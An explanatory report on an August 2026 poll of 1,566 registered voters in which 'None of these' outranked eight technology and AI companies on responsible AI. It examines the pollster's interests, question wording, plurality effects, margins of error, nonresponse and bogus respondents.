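# The August 2026 Voter Survey in Which "None of These" Beat Every AI Company on Responsible AI

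## The survey, the firms behind it and what it found

*Building Faster Than Trust* is a survey that asked 1,566 registered American voters for their opinions of eight major technology and artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The firm Veleonis and the polling company co/efficient released it on August 6, 2026. The press release, Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), is datelined Washington and Kansas City, Missouri.

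When asked about "responsible AI", a loose term for building and using AI with due care for its harms, more voters reportedly chose "None of these" than any one of the eight companies listed. Its share may still be well under half. Voters reportedly focused on jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs. Utility costs are a concern because the data centers that run AI use a great deal of power, many also use water for cooling, and people who live nearby worry about their own bills.

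The percentages behind these results are unconfirmed, as are the names of the eight companies, the exact questions and answer options, the dates and method of the interviews, and any differences by party or age. "None of these" came first, but its lead over the highest-ranked company is unknown. The headline would fit a lead of two points or thirty, though these would reflect very different views among voters.

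### Whom the firms questioned

Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults but a wider one than likely voters, the people a pollster expects to turn out. co/efficient's election polls tend to sample likely voters. *Survey of KS Senate Race* (Munce, 2020) reported on likely general election voters in Kansas, and co/efficient (2024) interviewed 1,006 likely general election voters for another poll in the same state. Sampling registered voters makes sense for a survey about companies, since the pollster doesn't need to predict who will vote. It still leaves out adults who are not registered, many of whom use AI at work or pay electricity bills.

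A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points by the textbook formula. The margin of error is the range around a poll's percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. co/efficient seems to use that formula without adjusting for weighting. It reported a margin of 3.09 points for its 2024 Kansas poll of 1,006 people, which matches the unadjusted formula, even though it had weighted the answers by age, gender, education, party registration and media market. The margin also doesn't account for question wording, which may affect a result like "None of these" more than chance does.

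Readers normally check wording in the topline, the published list of a poll's questions with the overall percentages for each answer. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the interview dates (February 17 to March 20, 2026), the number of people interviewed (1,330 US adults), how the center recruited and weighted them, and the margin of error. Many pollsters also publish crosstabs, tables that break down each answer by groups such as age or political leaning.

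### co/efficient and Veleonis

co/efficient is a political research and communications company whose president is Ryan Munce. On its website, co/efficient claims the trust of more than 700 campaigns and offers polling, focus groups, statistical models for targeting voters, text messaging, phone outreach, digital advertising and dashboards with AI features. It describes its purpose as helping clients learn what people think and "shape the narrative". The clients it names include Greg Steube, a Republican congressman from Florida, along with the YMCA and Arcadia Solar.

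Several of the firm's Kansas polls illustrate this work. Munce wrote the 2020 memo for a political action committee called Keep Kansas Great, two weeks before the Senate election. It put the Republican, Roger Marshall, ahead of Barbara Bollier by 51% to 39%, and described where he could still gain, "particularly with Republican voters". In July 2026 the firm was polling the Republican primary for Kansas governor week by week. These few examples do not establish that the firm is partisan, and *We Dominated the Polling Division* (2026), co/efficient's page about its prizes from a trade association of political consultants, also advertises "bipartisan proof" to issue advocacy groups. But the campaign work shows that clients usually pay for the firm's polls to learn which voters can be persuaded, and by what.

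Corporate work follows the same pattern. An older version of the company's website described a public affairs service in which co/efficient measured "stakeholder opinions" for companies and nonprofits and supplied communication tools for campaigns based on the results. A finding that voters don't see any big AI company as responsible also serves as an advertisement for that kind of service. The companies in the survey could hire the firm to repair their reputations, and groups that oppose their data centers or want stricter laws could hire it too.

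That is a commercial interest in the subject, but it falls well short of evidence that anyone manipulated the numbers. co/efficient has no obvious reason to want AI to look bad, since it sells AI tools itself and its awards page lists a gold for the use of AI in polling. It also has a reputation to protect among campaigns, which find out on election night whether their pollster was right. The August survey will never get that test because no one will hold a vote on which company is most responsible with AI. An error in its figures could therefore stand indefinitely.

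Less is certain about Veleonis, a limited liability company that issued the press release under its own name. What it sells, who its customers are and what it stands to gain from the finding are all unconfirmed. The most important unknown is who paid for the interviews. If Veleonis did, the survey is probably a way of introducing the firm to clients. If one of the eight companies or one of their opponents paid, a reader would want to know that first.

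### How the questions could have shaped the answers

Three unconfirmed details of the responsible-AI question would change how to read the result: whether voters could name one company or several, whether they could answer "unsure", and what they had heard earlier in the interview. *Kansas Governor* (2026), a poll from co/efficient, the AI survey's pollster, shows how much such details can matter. It is dated July 28, nine days before the AI survey came out, and the firm published every question in full, with all the answer options and crosstabs. None of its figures concern AI, and the two surveys may have used different methods.

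Leaving out an "unsure" option can inflate the share of respondents who choose "none". In Kansas, the firm asked Republican primary voters whether President Trump had endorsed anyone for governor, and if so whom. Respondents could name one of seven candidates, say he had endorsed nobody (2% did) or say they were unsure (18%). Without the "unsure" option, those 18% would have had to guess a name, choose "nobody" or refuse to answer. Even if only a minority had chosen "nobody", its share would have multiplied. If the AI survey offered "None of these" but not "unsure", voters with no view of the eight technology companies would have faced much the same choice.

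Many voters have no opinion even of people on their ballot. When co/efficient asked for opinions of Scott Schwab, one of the candidates, 48% were unsure and another 11% had never heard of him. The full questionnaire would show whether the firm also separated those two answers for the AI companies. This would be useful to know because some AI companies are household names and others are known mainly to people who follow the industry.

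The order of questions can matter just as much. The Kansas poll asked the same respondents about the governor's race twice in a single interview. Before the second question, interviewers told them that Trump had endorsed Ty Masterson. In the final week, this raised Masterson's support from 34% to 40% and cut the undecided from 22% to 17%. In the first week, when fewer voters already knew of the endorsement, it raised his support from 28% to 41%.

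Campaign pollsters do this on purpose to measure how much a message changes voters' answers, and co/efficient labels the second question "informed" to distinguish it from the first. The equivalent in the AI survey would be asking about lost jobs, false information and rising power bills before asking about responsibility. Voters who had just spent several minutes on the harms of AI would probably choose "None of these" more often than voters who hadn't. This concern doesn't apply if the responsibility question came first.

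### Jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs

The results on voters' concerns depend on the list people chose from, if there was one. If respondents can pick only one concern, a worry most of them share can end up with a small percentage. If they can pick several, two or three concerns can each reach a majority. Asking how worried people are about each concern separately usually produces the highest numbers.

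The way a pollster divides the list of answers also affects the results. In the July poll, co/efficient asked for the most important issue facing Kansas and offered ten issues plus "other". Two of the ten were about taxes. Property tax reform drew 22%, and "cutting taxes and wasteful government spending" drew 21%. A single entry for taxes might have drawn up to 43%, but the split made them look like two moderately popular causes. Combining water and electricity would have the opposite effect. If the AI survey put them into a single answer, it counted people who fear a higher bill together with people who fear that a reservoir will run low, and the total would be larger than for either worry alone.

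Overall figures can also hide large differences between groups. Among the Kansas Republicans, inflation was the top issue for 20% of moderates and 8% of conservatives. Concern about AI and jobs could differ just as sharply between young and retired voters, or it could be similar across all groups. The headline result fits either possibility, and a politician deciding whether to campaign on the issue would need to know which is true.

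### The claim in the title

In the title of the press release, the authors conclude that the leaders of American AI built the case for scale before earning public trust. Scale presumably means bigger models, more data centers and the money to pay for them. *Building Faster Than Trust* makes the same point.

A single survey is poorly suited to testing the claim that the companies expanded first and never won the public over, because it records how voters felt at about one moment. The August figures are consistent with that claim, but they are equally consistent with voters having once trusted the companies and then stopped, perhaps because of the expansion. Telling these apart would require answers to the same question from earlier dates. co/efficient repeated a question this way in Kansas and found that the share of primary voters with an unfavorable opinion of Vicki Schmidt, another candidate,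 rose from 31% to 49% in four weeks. Opinions of large companies probably change more slowly than opinions of a candidate under attack, but there is no reason to assume that they don't change.

The word "earning" also suggests that the companies have not yet done enough to deserve trust, which is a judgment about their conduct. Voters can report only whether they trust the companies. Their trust does not always match how a company behaves, and they may know little about how any of the companies tests its products.

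Voters may also have been judging the companies on more than AI. Veleonis describes the eight as "major technology and AI companies", a broader group than the laboratories that build the most advanced models. Most people may know a large technology company for its phones, online shop or social network. A voter who refuses to call such a company responsible may be thinking of AI, or of a decade of arguments over privacy and children's screen time. The authors' conclusion about AI leaders depends on most voters having thought of AI.

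## Why "None of these" can come first

When voters pick a company from a list, they mostly reveal comparative trust, which means trusting one company more than the others on the list. Absolute trust means trusting a company whatever one thinks of the others. A reader of the August headline could easily conclude that American voters trust no AI company, but that conclusion is about absolute trust.

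Voters can choose "None of these" to say that none of the eight companies is good enough, which is an absolute judgment. But the pollster counts it alongside eight answers that compare the companies with each other.

If more than half of voters had chosen "None of these" out of distrust, the reader could conclude that no company on the list has the trust of a majority. If fewer than half chose it, the reader must also assume that voters who named one company distrust the other seven. Either way, the reader has to treat calling a company responsible as the same thing as trusting it.

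The assumption that responsibility equals trust is only roughly right, and the other assumptions are weaker. *Measuring issue ownership with survey questions*, an experiment with different wordings of questions about political parties, found that answers about which party is most competent on an issue depend heavily on what people think of the party in general. Similarly, a voter might call a company responsible with AI because they like its search engine.

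### A plurality without a majority

"None of these" won a plurality, which means it got the largest share of answers but not necessarily a majority. As a hypothetical example, suppose 28% of voters chose "None of these" and the eight companies got 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3%. "None of these" would win by 12 points, even though 72% of voters named a company. Among 1,566 respondents, about 1,130 would have named a company and 440 would have chosen "None of these".

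Voters who think well of at least one company are split among eight answers, while voters who reject them all have only one. The longer the list, the more this helps "None of these". With nine possible answers, it could come first with 12% if each company got 11%. If two of those companies merged and kept their supporters, the new company would have 22% and "None of these" would come second, even though no voter had changed their mind.

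A single answer per voter is also very little evidence of how much voters trust any one company in absolute terms. The leading company in the example has 16%. Its true approval could be as high as 72%, if everyone who named a rival also considers it responsible, or as low as zero, if everyone who named it chose it only as the least bad of the eight and nobody else approves of it.

### If voters could name several companies

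Suppose opinions stay exactly the same, but the pollster now lets voters name every company they consider responsible. The same 28% choose "None of these". The other 72% name two and a half companies each on average, which might give these results, also invented:

| Answer | One answer per voter | As many as apply |
|---|---|---|
| "None of these" | 28% | 28% |
| Company A | 16% | 45% |
| Company B | 14% | 38% |
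| Company C | 12% | 32% |
| Company D | 10% | 25% |
| Company E | 8% | 18% |
| Company F | 5% | 10% |
| Company G | 4% | 7% |
| Company H | 3% | 5% |

"None of these" drops from first place to fourth. First place would therefore mean much more when voters can name several companies, because it would show that fewer than 28% of voters were willing to call any given company responsible. The August result is considerably worse for the industry if co/efficient allowed several choices than if it allowed only one.

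Even then, the companies' figures would probably be too low, because people tend to stop ticking boxes before they reach the end of a list. Lau and Kennedy (2019) tested this at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*. They asked 4,581 adults about bad experiences. A random half ticked items on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes/no figures were 8 percentage points higher on average. For example, 52% of the yes/no group said a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% of the list group. The ranking of the experiences was nearly the same in both groups.

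The gap can be far larger for opinions. In an earlier Pew experiment, 44% of respondents ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list of personal traits, while 78% said yes to it in the yes/no format, which moved it from fourth place to second. Lau and Kennedy could not fully explain such a large difference, but noted that vague attitudes are generally more sensitive to format than concrete events. Whether a company is responsible with AI seems at least as vague as honor and duty.

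The higher figure may still be wrong. Lau and Kennedy had good reason to believe the yes/no answers about bad experiences, since few people would invent a bankruptcy or a drug problem. That reason doesn't apply to opinions, and some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them.

An answer's position also affects how often people choose it. In a Pew list of personal traits whose order varied between respondents, 57% ticked whichever trait came first and 42% whichever came last. Pollsters usually put "None of these" last, which may reduce its share when people read the list on a screen. On the telephone, the last position may help, because listeners remember best what they have just heard. Co/efficient's method of reaching respondents is unconfirmed, so even the direction of this effect is unknown.

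### Voters who name a company they don't trust

The survey can also make companies look more trusted than they are. A voter may think that all eight companies are careless, but name the one that seems slightly less careless. This is an honest answer to a comparative question, but the pollster counts it with the answers of people who admire the company. If half of the 72% in the example answered this way, then 64% of voters would trust no company, more than twice the share that chose "None of these".

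SciPinion collected 229 answers to a question about trust in AI developers, many from people who mention research or clinical work. One respondent chose Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained that it's "probably unwise to put too much trust in any given company". Another picked Google "probably because i use them a lot". A third chose the answer for people who trust no AI company, and added in Russian that they sometimes use AI anyway. These few remarks come from an unrepresentative group, but they show that people's answers can match their opinions only loosely.

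Two psychologists have studied when people refuse to choose between options they dislike. *Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting* (Su and Shenhav, 2026) found that people often opt out when asked to pick the better of two bad candidates, but not when asked to reject the worse one. An earlier poster on the same research, *Rejection-based choices discourage voters from opting out* (Su and Shenhav, 2024), describes the method. Participants gave their views on 13 political issues. The researchers then invented candidates who shared those views to varying degrees, and showed each participant 100 ballots, each with two candidates and the option of not voting.

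People chose between the two candidates mainly by how much better one was than the other (comparative trust, in this report's terms), but whether they voted at all depended mainly on how good the two were overall (absolute trust). This is the best evidence that "None of these" can express real distrust of every company on a list.

Su and Shenhav also polled independent voters before the 2024 presidential election, with about 480 people answering each version of the question. In May, 32.9% of those asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump were undecided, compared with only 19.9% of those asked whom they would vote against. In September, with Kamala Harris in place of Biden, the figures were 22.9% and 14.6%. Many people who wouldn't name a favorite evidently still had a preference.

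A question about the least responsible AI company might therefore draw fewer "None of these" answers than a question about the most responsible one, even if voters' opinions were the same. The companies' ranking might change too, since a company that some voters admire and others loathe can come near the top of both lists.

### Voters who don't know the companies

Participants in the ballot experiment always saw where the candidates stood, so ignorance played little part, though it plays a large part in real elections. Nevada has offered voters a "none" option for many offices since the mid-1970s. *Unhappy, Uninformed, or Uninterested?* (Damore, Waters and Bowler, 2011) studied how people used it up to 2010.

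According to Damore's summary of the findings in the Las Vegas Sun, voters chose "none" more often in races where they had less information, such as primaries and nonpartisan elections, and in races that many others left blank. There was some protest voting, since "none" gained votes in contests for the most powerful offices, but the effect was small, at about 1.3%. "None" beat every candidate in four party primaries between 1976 and 1986. Two were for secretary of state and treasurer, which suggests a lack of information more than protest.

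Voters know some AI companies much better than others. The *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight, asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 which AI tools they had heard of. Of these adults, 90% had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT and 83% had heard of Google's Gemini. Recognition was lower for Claude and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, at 51% each, and for the search tool Perplexity, at 27%.

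People rarely name a company they have never heard of, so lesser-known firms are at a disadvantage. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each won the votes of 20% of the people who had heard of it. ChatGPT's maker would get 18% of all votes and Claude's maker about 10%. That gap would come from how well known each product is, though readers could mistake it for a difference in how the two companies behave.

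The handicap also depends on which name the pollster prints. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 and listed companies without their products. Awareness was 96% for Google and Amazon, 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI. Verasight had listed xAI as "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", and awareness was 36 points higher. The two samples differ, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. co/efficient could have changed a company's result considerably by adding the name of its chatbot.

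Awareness also varies between groups. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and men were 25.5 points more likely than women to have heard of the chipmaker Nvidia. If Democrats named Anthropic more often in the August survey, that could be partly because more of them had heard of it.

Unfamiliar names explain why small firms do badly, but little of the vote for "None of these". Only 4% of Verasight's respondents had not heard of any of the tools on its list. At least 92% of the registered voters Alvarez and colleagues surveyed knew each of the five big technology companies. If the August list included a few of these companies, almost every voter could have chosen one they recognized.

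Many voters have no idea how the companies behave. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April. When asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. For someone in that position, "None of these" may be the most honest answer on the list, and choosing it doesn't mean they have judged the companies.

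### Indifference and the missing "unsure"

A voter may also know the companies and not care which is the most responsible. Such indifference is hard to measure, but the ballot experiment gives a hint. Participants opted out mainly when both candidates were bad, and much less often when the two were equally good. A voter who considers all eight companies fairly responsible would probably still name one. But a voter who is bored by the whole subject may choose "None of these" because it takes no thought.

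When a question lets people say they don't know, many may do so. Verasight asked respondents whom they trusted more to determine whether an AI model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If Verasight had offered "neither" instead of that last answer, someone might have issued a press release saying that Americans trust neither the government nor Anthropic, when most of them had no opinion.

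SciPinion's list offered both kinds of answer, "None — I don't trust any AI company" and "I don't have a clear view on this". Researchers disagree about what a "no opinion" option does, although separating the two answers seems an obvious improvement. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) set out the two positions in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. Many experienced researchers expect the option to remove the pressure on people with no opinion to make one up. Others fear that it tempts people who could give an opinion to avoid the effort.

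An experiment in Britain gives some support to that fear. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, studied answers such as "neither agree nor disagree". In 2008, interviewers asked 3,113 people face to face about one of three subjects: the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to explain why. Only 16%, 13% and 25% of them, respectively, really held a middle opinion. Most of the rest had no opinion.

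To try to fix this, the researchers ran a second survey of 2,084 people and printed "don't know" on the card of possible answers for a random half. On the European Commission, this raised the share of "don't know" answers by 7 points, but the increase came entirely from answers that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The share of "neither" answers did not fall, and it did not fall on genetically modified food either.

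If voters behaved the same way in the August survey, an "unsure" option would have taken votes from the companies and left "None of these" with a larger lead. So if the survey had no such option, that did not necessarily inflate the headline result. But the comparison is loose, because a "neither" answer is the midpoint of a scale, while "None of these" rejects a whole list. Sturgis and colleagues also deliberately chose obscure subjects. They attribute the "neither" answers to embarrassment, because people who claimed an interest in the subject were especially likely to hide their ignorance this way. Embarrassment is probably weaker when people answer alone on a screen.

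### A question that would measure absolute trust

To measure absolute trust, a pollster has to ask about each company separately. One possible wording is "How much do you trust this company to develop and use AI responsibly?", with the answers "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" and "don't know". That way, no company loses votes to a more popular rival. The scale also avoids the tendency of yes/no questions to encourage agreement.

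Morning Consult, which tracks opinions of brands, uses nearly this format. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 17% of American adults trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 9% distrusted it, and 73% didn't know or had no opinion. For OpenAI, the figures were 32%, 23% and 44%. Almost twice as many people trusted OpenAI, so it would probably beat Anthropic on a list. But Anthropic had the better ratio of trust to distrust, and a question that asks for one name cannot show both facts.

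co/efficient already rates candidates one at a time in its Kansas polls, and the same format would have separated dislike of the eight companies from ignorance of them.

Separate ratings also distinguish people who reject every item from people who skip the question. In a US Bureau of Labor Statistics experiment on household appliances, 1.8% of respondents who saw a list ticked nothing, and they could have been doing either. Among those asked yes/no questions, 1.0% skipped the whole set and 0.6% answered no to every item.

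The overall percentage for each company would still not show how many voters trust none of them. Suppose separate ratings showed that 30% of voters trust each of the eight companies. If the same 30% trust all eight, then 70% trust none. If different voters trust different companies, every voter could trust at least one. To find out, the pollster would have to go through the individual interviews and count the people who gave no company a positive rating, separating those who distrust all eight from those who don't know.

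## How well 1,566 respondents speak for American voters

A sample of 1,566 people can describe well over 150 million registered voters quite accurately, provided that chance alone decided who was in it. The error due to chance then depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the population. If a share p of n respondents gave an answer, its margin of error at 95% confidence is:

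1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true percentage. The margin is widest when p is 50%, which is why pollsters quote that case. With 1,566 people and p at 50%, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points and the margin is ±2.5 points. For an answer with 28%, the share "None of these" had in the invented example, the margin is ±2.2 points.

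### How weighting widens the margin

Respondents rarely match the electorate exactly, so pollsters weight some more heavily than others. If too few young voters respond, each one may count as two, which also magnifies any chance differences between those who responded and young voters as a whole. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the survey's estimates. A common approximation is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where n is the number of respondents and w is each respondent's weight. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect is 1.25.

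The August survey's design effect is unconfirmed, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported one of 1.68 for its early 2026 poll on AI. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so, for illustration, the same figure would widen the August survey's margin by about 30%, from ±2.5 to ±3.2 points. The 1,566 interviews would then give about as much precision as 930 unweighted ones.

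Other careful polls suggest that a design effect of 1.68 is on the high side of normal. *Survey Methodology*, for a July 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, gives a margin of error of ±3.7 points for 1,165 adults, which implies a design effect of nearly 1.7. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives ±1.8 points for 3,488 adults, which implies only about 1.2.

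Many pollsters, apparently including co/efficient, skip this step. Napolitan News Service, for example, reported a margin of error of ±3.1 points, the figure from the plain formula, for an online survey of 1,000 registered voters in December 2025.

### The lead over the top company

The headline result is a gap between two answers, and a gap has its own margin. If a sample happens to include too many people who choose "None of these", it will probably include too few who choose the leading company, so the two errors tend to push the gap in the same direction. For shares p1 and p2 of answers to one question, the variance of the gap is:

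(p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / n

"None of these" got 28% and the leading company got 16%, so the variance of the 12-point gap is (0.44 − 0.0144) / 1,566, or about 0.00027. Multiplying its square root by 1.96 gives a margin of error of ±3.2 points. The true lead would probably be between 9 and 15 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

If "None of these" led a company by only 18% to 16%, the margin of error on that 2-point gap would be ±2.9 points, so the company might be ahead among all voters. The formula works even if voters could name several companies, because nobody can sensibly choose both "None of these" and a company.

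Subgroups have much wider margins. For a subgroup of 400 people, perhaps voters under 40 or independents, the margin on a single answer is ±4.9 points. The margin on the difference between two groups of that size is ±6.9 points, so a five-point difference could easily be chance.

| Estimate | Plain formula | With a design effect of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with 50%, all 1,566 voters | ±2.5 | ±3.2 |
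| An answer with 28%, all 1,566 voters | ±2.2 | ±2.9 |
| The gap between 28% and 16% | ±3.2 | ±4.2 |
| An answer with 50%, a subgroup of 400 | ±4.9 | ±6.4 |

### Who answers

All these margins assume that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and most people don't answer. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 86% of invited panel members took part, but the cumulative response rate was only 3% because many people had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The cumulative rate for AP-NORC's poll was 7.4%.

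The error from nonresponse is the share of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who did and those who didn't. If 3% respond, and they choose "None of these" 5 points more often than everyone else would have, the published share is almost 5 points too high. Interviewing ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error to less than a point but would not correct this error.

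The direction of any such error in the August survey is hard to guess. People who distrust technology companies may be less willing to tap a link from a stranger, which would lower the share for "None of these". But people angry about AI may be more willing to spend ten minutes on the subject if the invitation mentions it, which would raise that share.

Weighting corrects part of the problem. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Past vote is especially useful in political polls because officials have counted the votes and it predicts many opinions. Nobody has counted how many Americans distrust AI companies, so a pollster can't weight to that figure. If distrustful people answer less often than trusting people of the same age, education and party, the weights will not correct for it.

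The margin of error also doesn't account for question order and wording, which can change results much more than chance does, as they did in co/efficient's Kansas polls.

### Random samples and volunteers

Whether a poll's margin of error is meaningful depends on how the pollster finds respondents. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For the panel behind AP-NORC's poll, NORC draws addresses at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households, then contacts the households by mail, email, telephone or a visit. It selects the respondents for each poll at random from the panel. Those who prefer not to use the web can answer by telephone, as 53 people did in July.

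An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, so nobody knows what chance each voter had of being in the sample. Pollsters try to make up for this with quotas and weights. Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, polled 1,033 registered voters on AI in June 2026 and explained its method clearly. It found respondents through an online sample exchange, a marketplace where pollsters buy interviews. It set quotas for nine characteristics, including income and ideology, and then weighted the results.

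Narrative Strategies warned that a traditional margin of error "does not strictly apply" to such a sample, and gave ±3.0 points as a comparable estimate. It described this figure as adjusted for weighting, but the formula without that adjustment gives the same result, so either the quotas had left almost nothing for the weights to correct or the adjustment was too small to matter. The figure can't account for differences between people who sign up for surveys and people who never would.

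Opt-in samples can still be useful. Alvarez and colleagues drew the voters for their study of company awareness from the online panel of the polling firm YouGov. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, then its head of survey methods, acknowledged that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results on a broad question asked of all adults, such as approval of the president. She said that opt-in polls have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behaviors. She also said that some probability polls were far off in recent elections because of bad weighting.

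By that standard, an opt-in sample could give a roughly accurate overall share for "None of these" but a badly wrong breakdown by age.

Co/efficient may have used an opt-in panel, but this is unconfirmed. As a campaign pollster, it might instead have drawn names from a voter file, a database of registered voters, and contacted them by text message or telephone. People can't volunteer for that kind of sample, which makes fraud difficult, but few of those contacted respond, and the file may lack a working number for many voters.

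### Bogus and AI-generated answers

Opt-in surveys pay a small reward, and some people fill in as many as they can without reading the questions. Kennedy calculated that a person with five AI bots, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. The same person could earn about $22 a month from Pew's panel, which people can't sign up for and where each member gets fewer than two surveys a month.

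The best recent evidence on how common this is comes from another Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Pew uses probability panels itself, so it has some stake in the comparison with opt-in polls, but the study is open about its methods. It used a November 2024 opt-in survey that asked 11,114 adults four trap questions, to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four.

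Mercer also checked the open-ended answers. About 12% were problematic, mostly because they had nothing to do with the question. Only 1% looked AI-generated, but Mercer cautioned that these were easy to spot and that subtler ones may have gone undetected. The interviews are two years old, and language models have become much better at imitating people since then.

Such respondents tend to say yes and to choose options near the top of a list. Across 13 questions whose answer order varied, moving an option to the top raised its share by 7 points on average. After Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the effect fell to 3 points.

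If the August survey had many bogus respondents, they probably reduced the measured lead of "None of these." Suppose 18% of respondents chose blindly among nine answers, adding 2 points to each. Among genuine respondents, "None of these" would then have about 32% instead of 28%, and the leading company would have 17% instead of 16%. The gap between them would be almost 15 points, not 12. If "None of these" was the last option, as it usually is, it would have received fewer of the blind choices, and its share among genuine respondents would be higher still.

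On the questions about voters' worries, bogus respondents would instead have inflated every figure if co/efficient asked people to say yes or no to each concern. False answers can also appear to show a trend that never happened. Meneses, in *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, cites a widely publicized 2024 survey that reported a rise in British church attendance and was later withdrawn.

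Checking respondents against a voter file, a seemingly obvious remedy for a survey of registered voters, made the data worse when Mercer tried it. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and Pew found 73% of those in the file. The people who refused were better respondents. Of them, 3% said yes to at least ten of 15 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some cheats had evidently supplied details that matched a real voter. Trap questions and a commercial screening service both worked better, but neither solved the problem completely.

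### co/efficient's record

co/efficient's accuracy varied widely between two elections. Its 2020 Senate poll in Kansas had Roger Marshall 12 points ahead, and he won by about 11.

The firm did much worse in the 2025 election for governor of New Jersey. Its late poll had Democrat Mikie Sherrill ahead of Republican Jack Ciattarelli by 48% to 47%, according to WPG Talk Radio's *Who's Winning for New Jersey Governor*. Sherrill won by more than 13 points, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey gubernatorial and lieutenant gubernatorial election, 2025*.

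Other pollsters also underestimated Sherrill's margin. Emerson College Polling's *New Jersey Voters Give Sherrill Slight Edge* (2025) also showed a one-point race, at 49% to 48%. Quinnipiac University's *NJ Governor's Race* (2025) came closer, with Sherrill ahead by 51% to 43%, but was still more than 5 points too low. Emerson's nearly identical result weakens the case for attributing co/efficient's error, which favored the Republican, to its Republican clients.

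A rating based on many elections is more informative than results from two races. The best-known ratings come from the statistician Nate Silver, whose newsletter Silver Bulletin grades pollsters by their past accuracy and by whether they belong to professional polling organizations. According to Media Bias Fact Check's *Credible Pollsters Used by MBFC*, last updated in March 2026, co/efficient is among the firms with at least a B+ by Silver's method. This second-hand report does not give the firm's exact grade, but it suggests a respectable record.

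That record is good evidence that co/efficient can find voters and weight their answers competently, but how far it applies to the AI survey is debatable. Election polls use a nearly standard question with the names on the ballot. There is no standard way to ask about responsible AI, so a pollster who predicts elections well can still write a misleading question about it.

### Polls from firms with something to sell

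A company can pay for an honest survey and still mislead people by publishing only the results that help it. Veleonis chose what to put in its press release, and it is unconfirmed whether the survey included other questions with less striking answers. A newspaper might also drop its dullest findings, but it has less to gain from a particular answer.

FiftyPlusOne, which publishes averages of election polls, includes polls by campaigns and partisan groups but gives them less weight and shifts them one point toward the sponsor's opponent. It also seems sensible to discount commercial polls for their sponsors' interests rather than discard them, although a one-point correction would be arbitrary for a survey like this one because there are no election results from which to estimate the usual bias.

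Readers have to rely on what pollsters disclose instead. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, expects its members to publish who paid for and conducted a survey, the exact questions, the population, how they recruited and interviewed people, the dates, the sample size, the weighting and the data quality checks. They should also describe how precise the results are, with extra care if the sample was not random.

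AP-NORC covers nearly all of this in a statement of about a page. It also reports that NORC discarded 83 interviews because people had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer to every item in a grid. Narrative Strategies has commercial interests, as Veleonis does, yet it published its full questionnaire and described its quotas and weights.

In its August release, Veleonis identifies the two firms, the population and the number of respondents. It is unconfirmed whether the firms disclosed the other items on the association's list. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove they withheld anything, especially as co/efficient was so open about its July poll in Kansas.

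Events in 2026 have made it more important for pollsters to publish their full questions, crosstabs and weights. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reported that Median Strategies had invented polls in Wisconsin and Los Angeles as a "short-term social experiment". Some pollsters blamed the media and poll trackers for not vetting them. There is no comparable allegation against co/efficient, which has polled publicly for years under its president's name. But a fabricated poll can also include a sample size, and it's much harder to fake a complete set of documents that agree with one another.

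## What "responsible AI" means to voters, companies and expert graders

"Responsible AI" has no agreed definition, so voters in the August survey may have interpreted it differently. One voter could have taken it to mean keeping people employed and another to mean stopping a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon, and co/efficient would have counted their answers together.

Other pollsters also leave "responsible" undefined. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 79% didn't trust businesses to do this, more than in any other age group. Because the question covers every business that uses AI, including a supermarket that schedules shifts with it, their answers are weak evidence of how much they trust the companies that build AI models.

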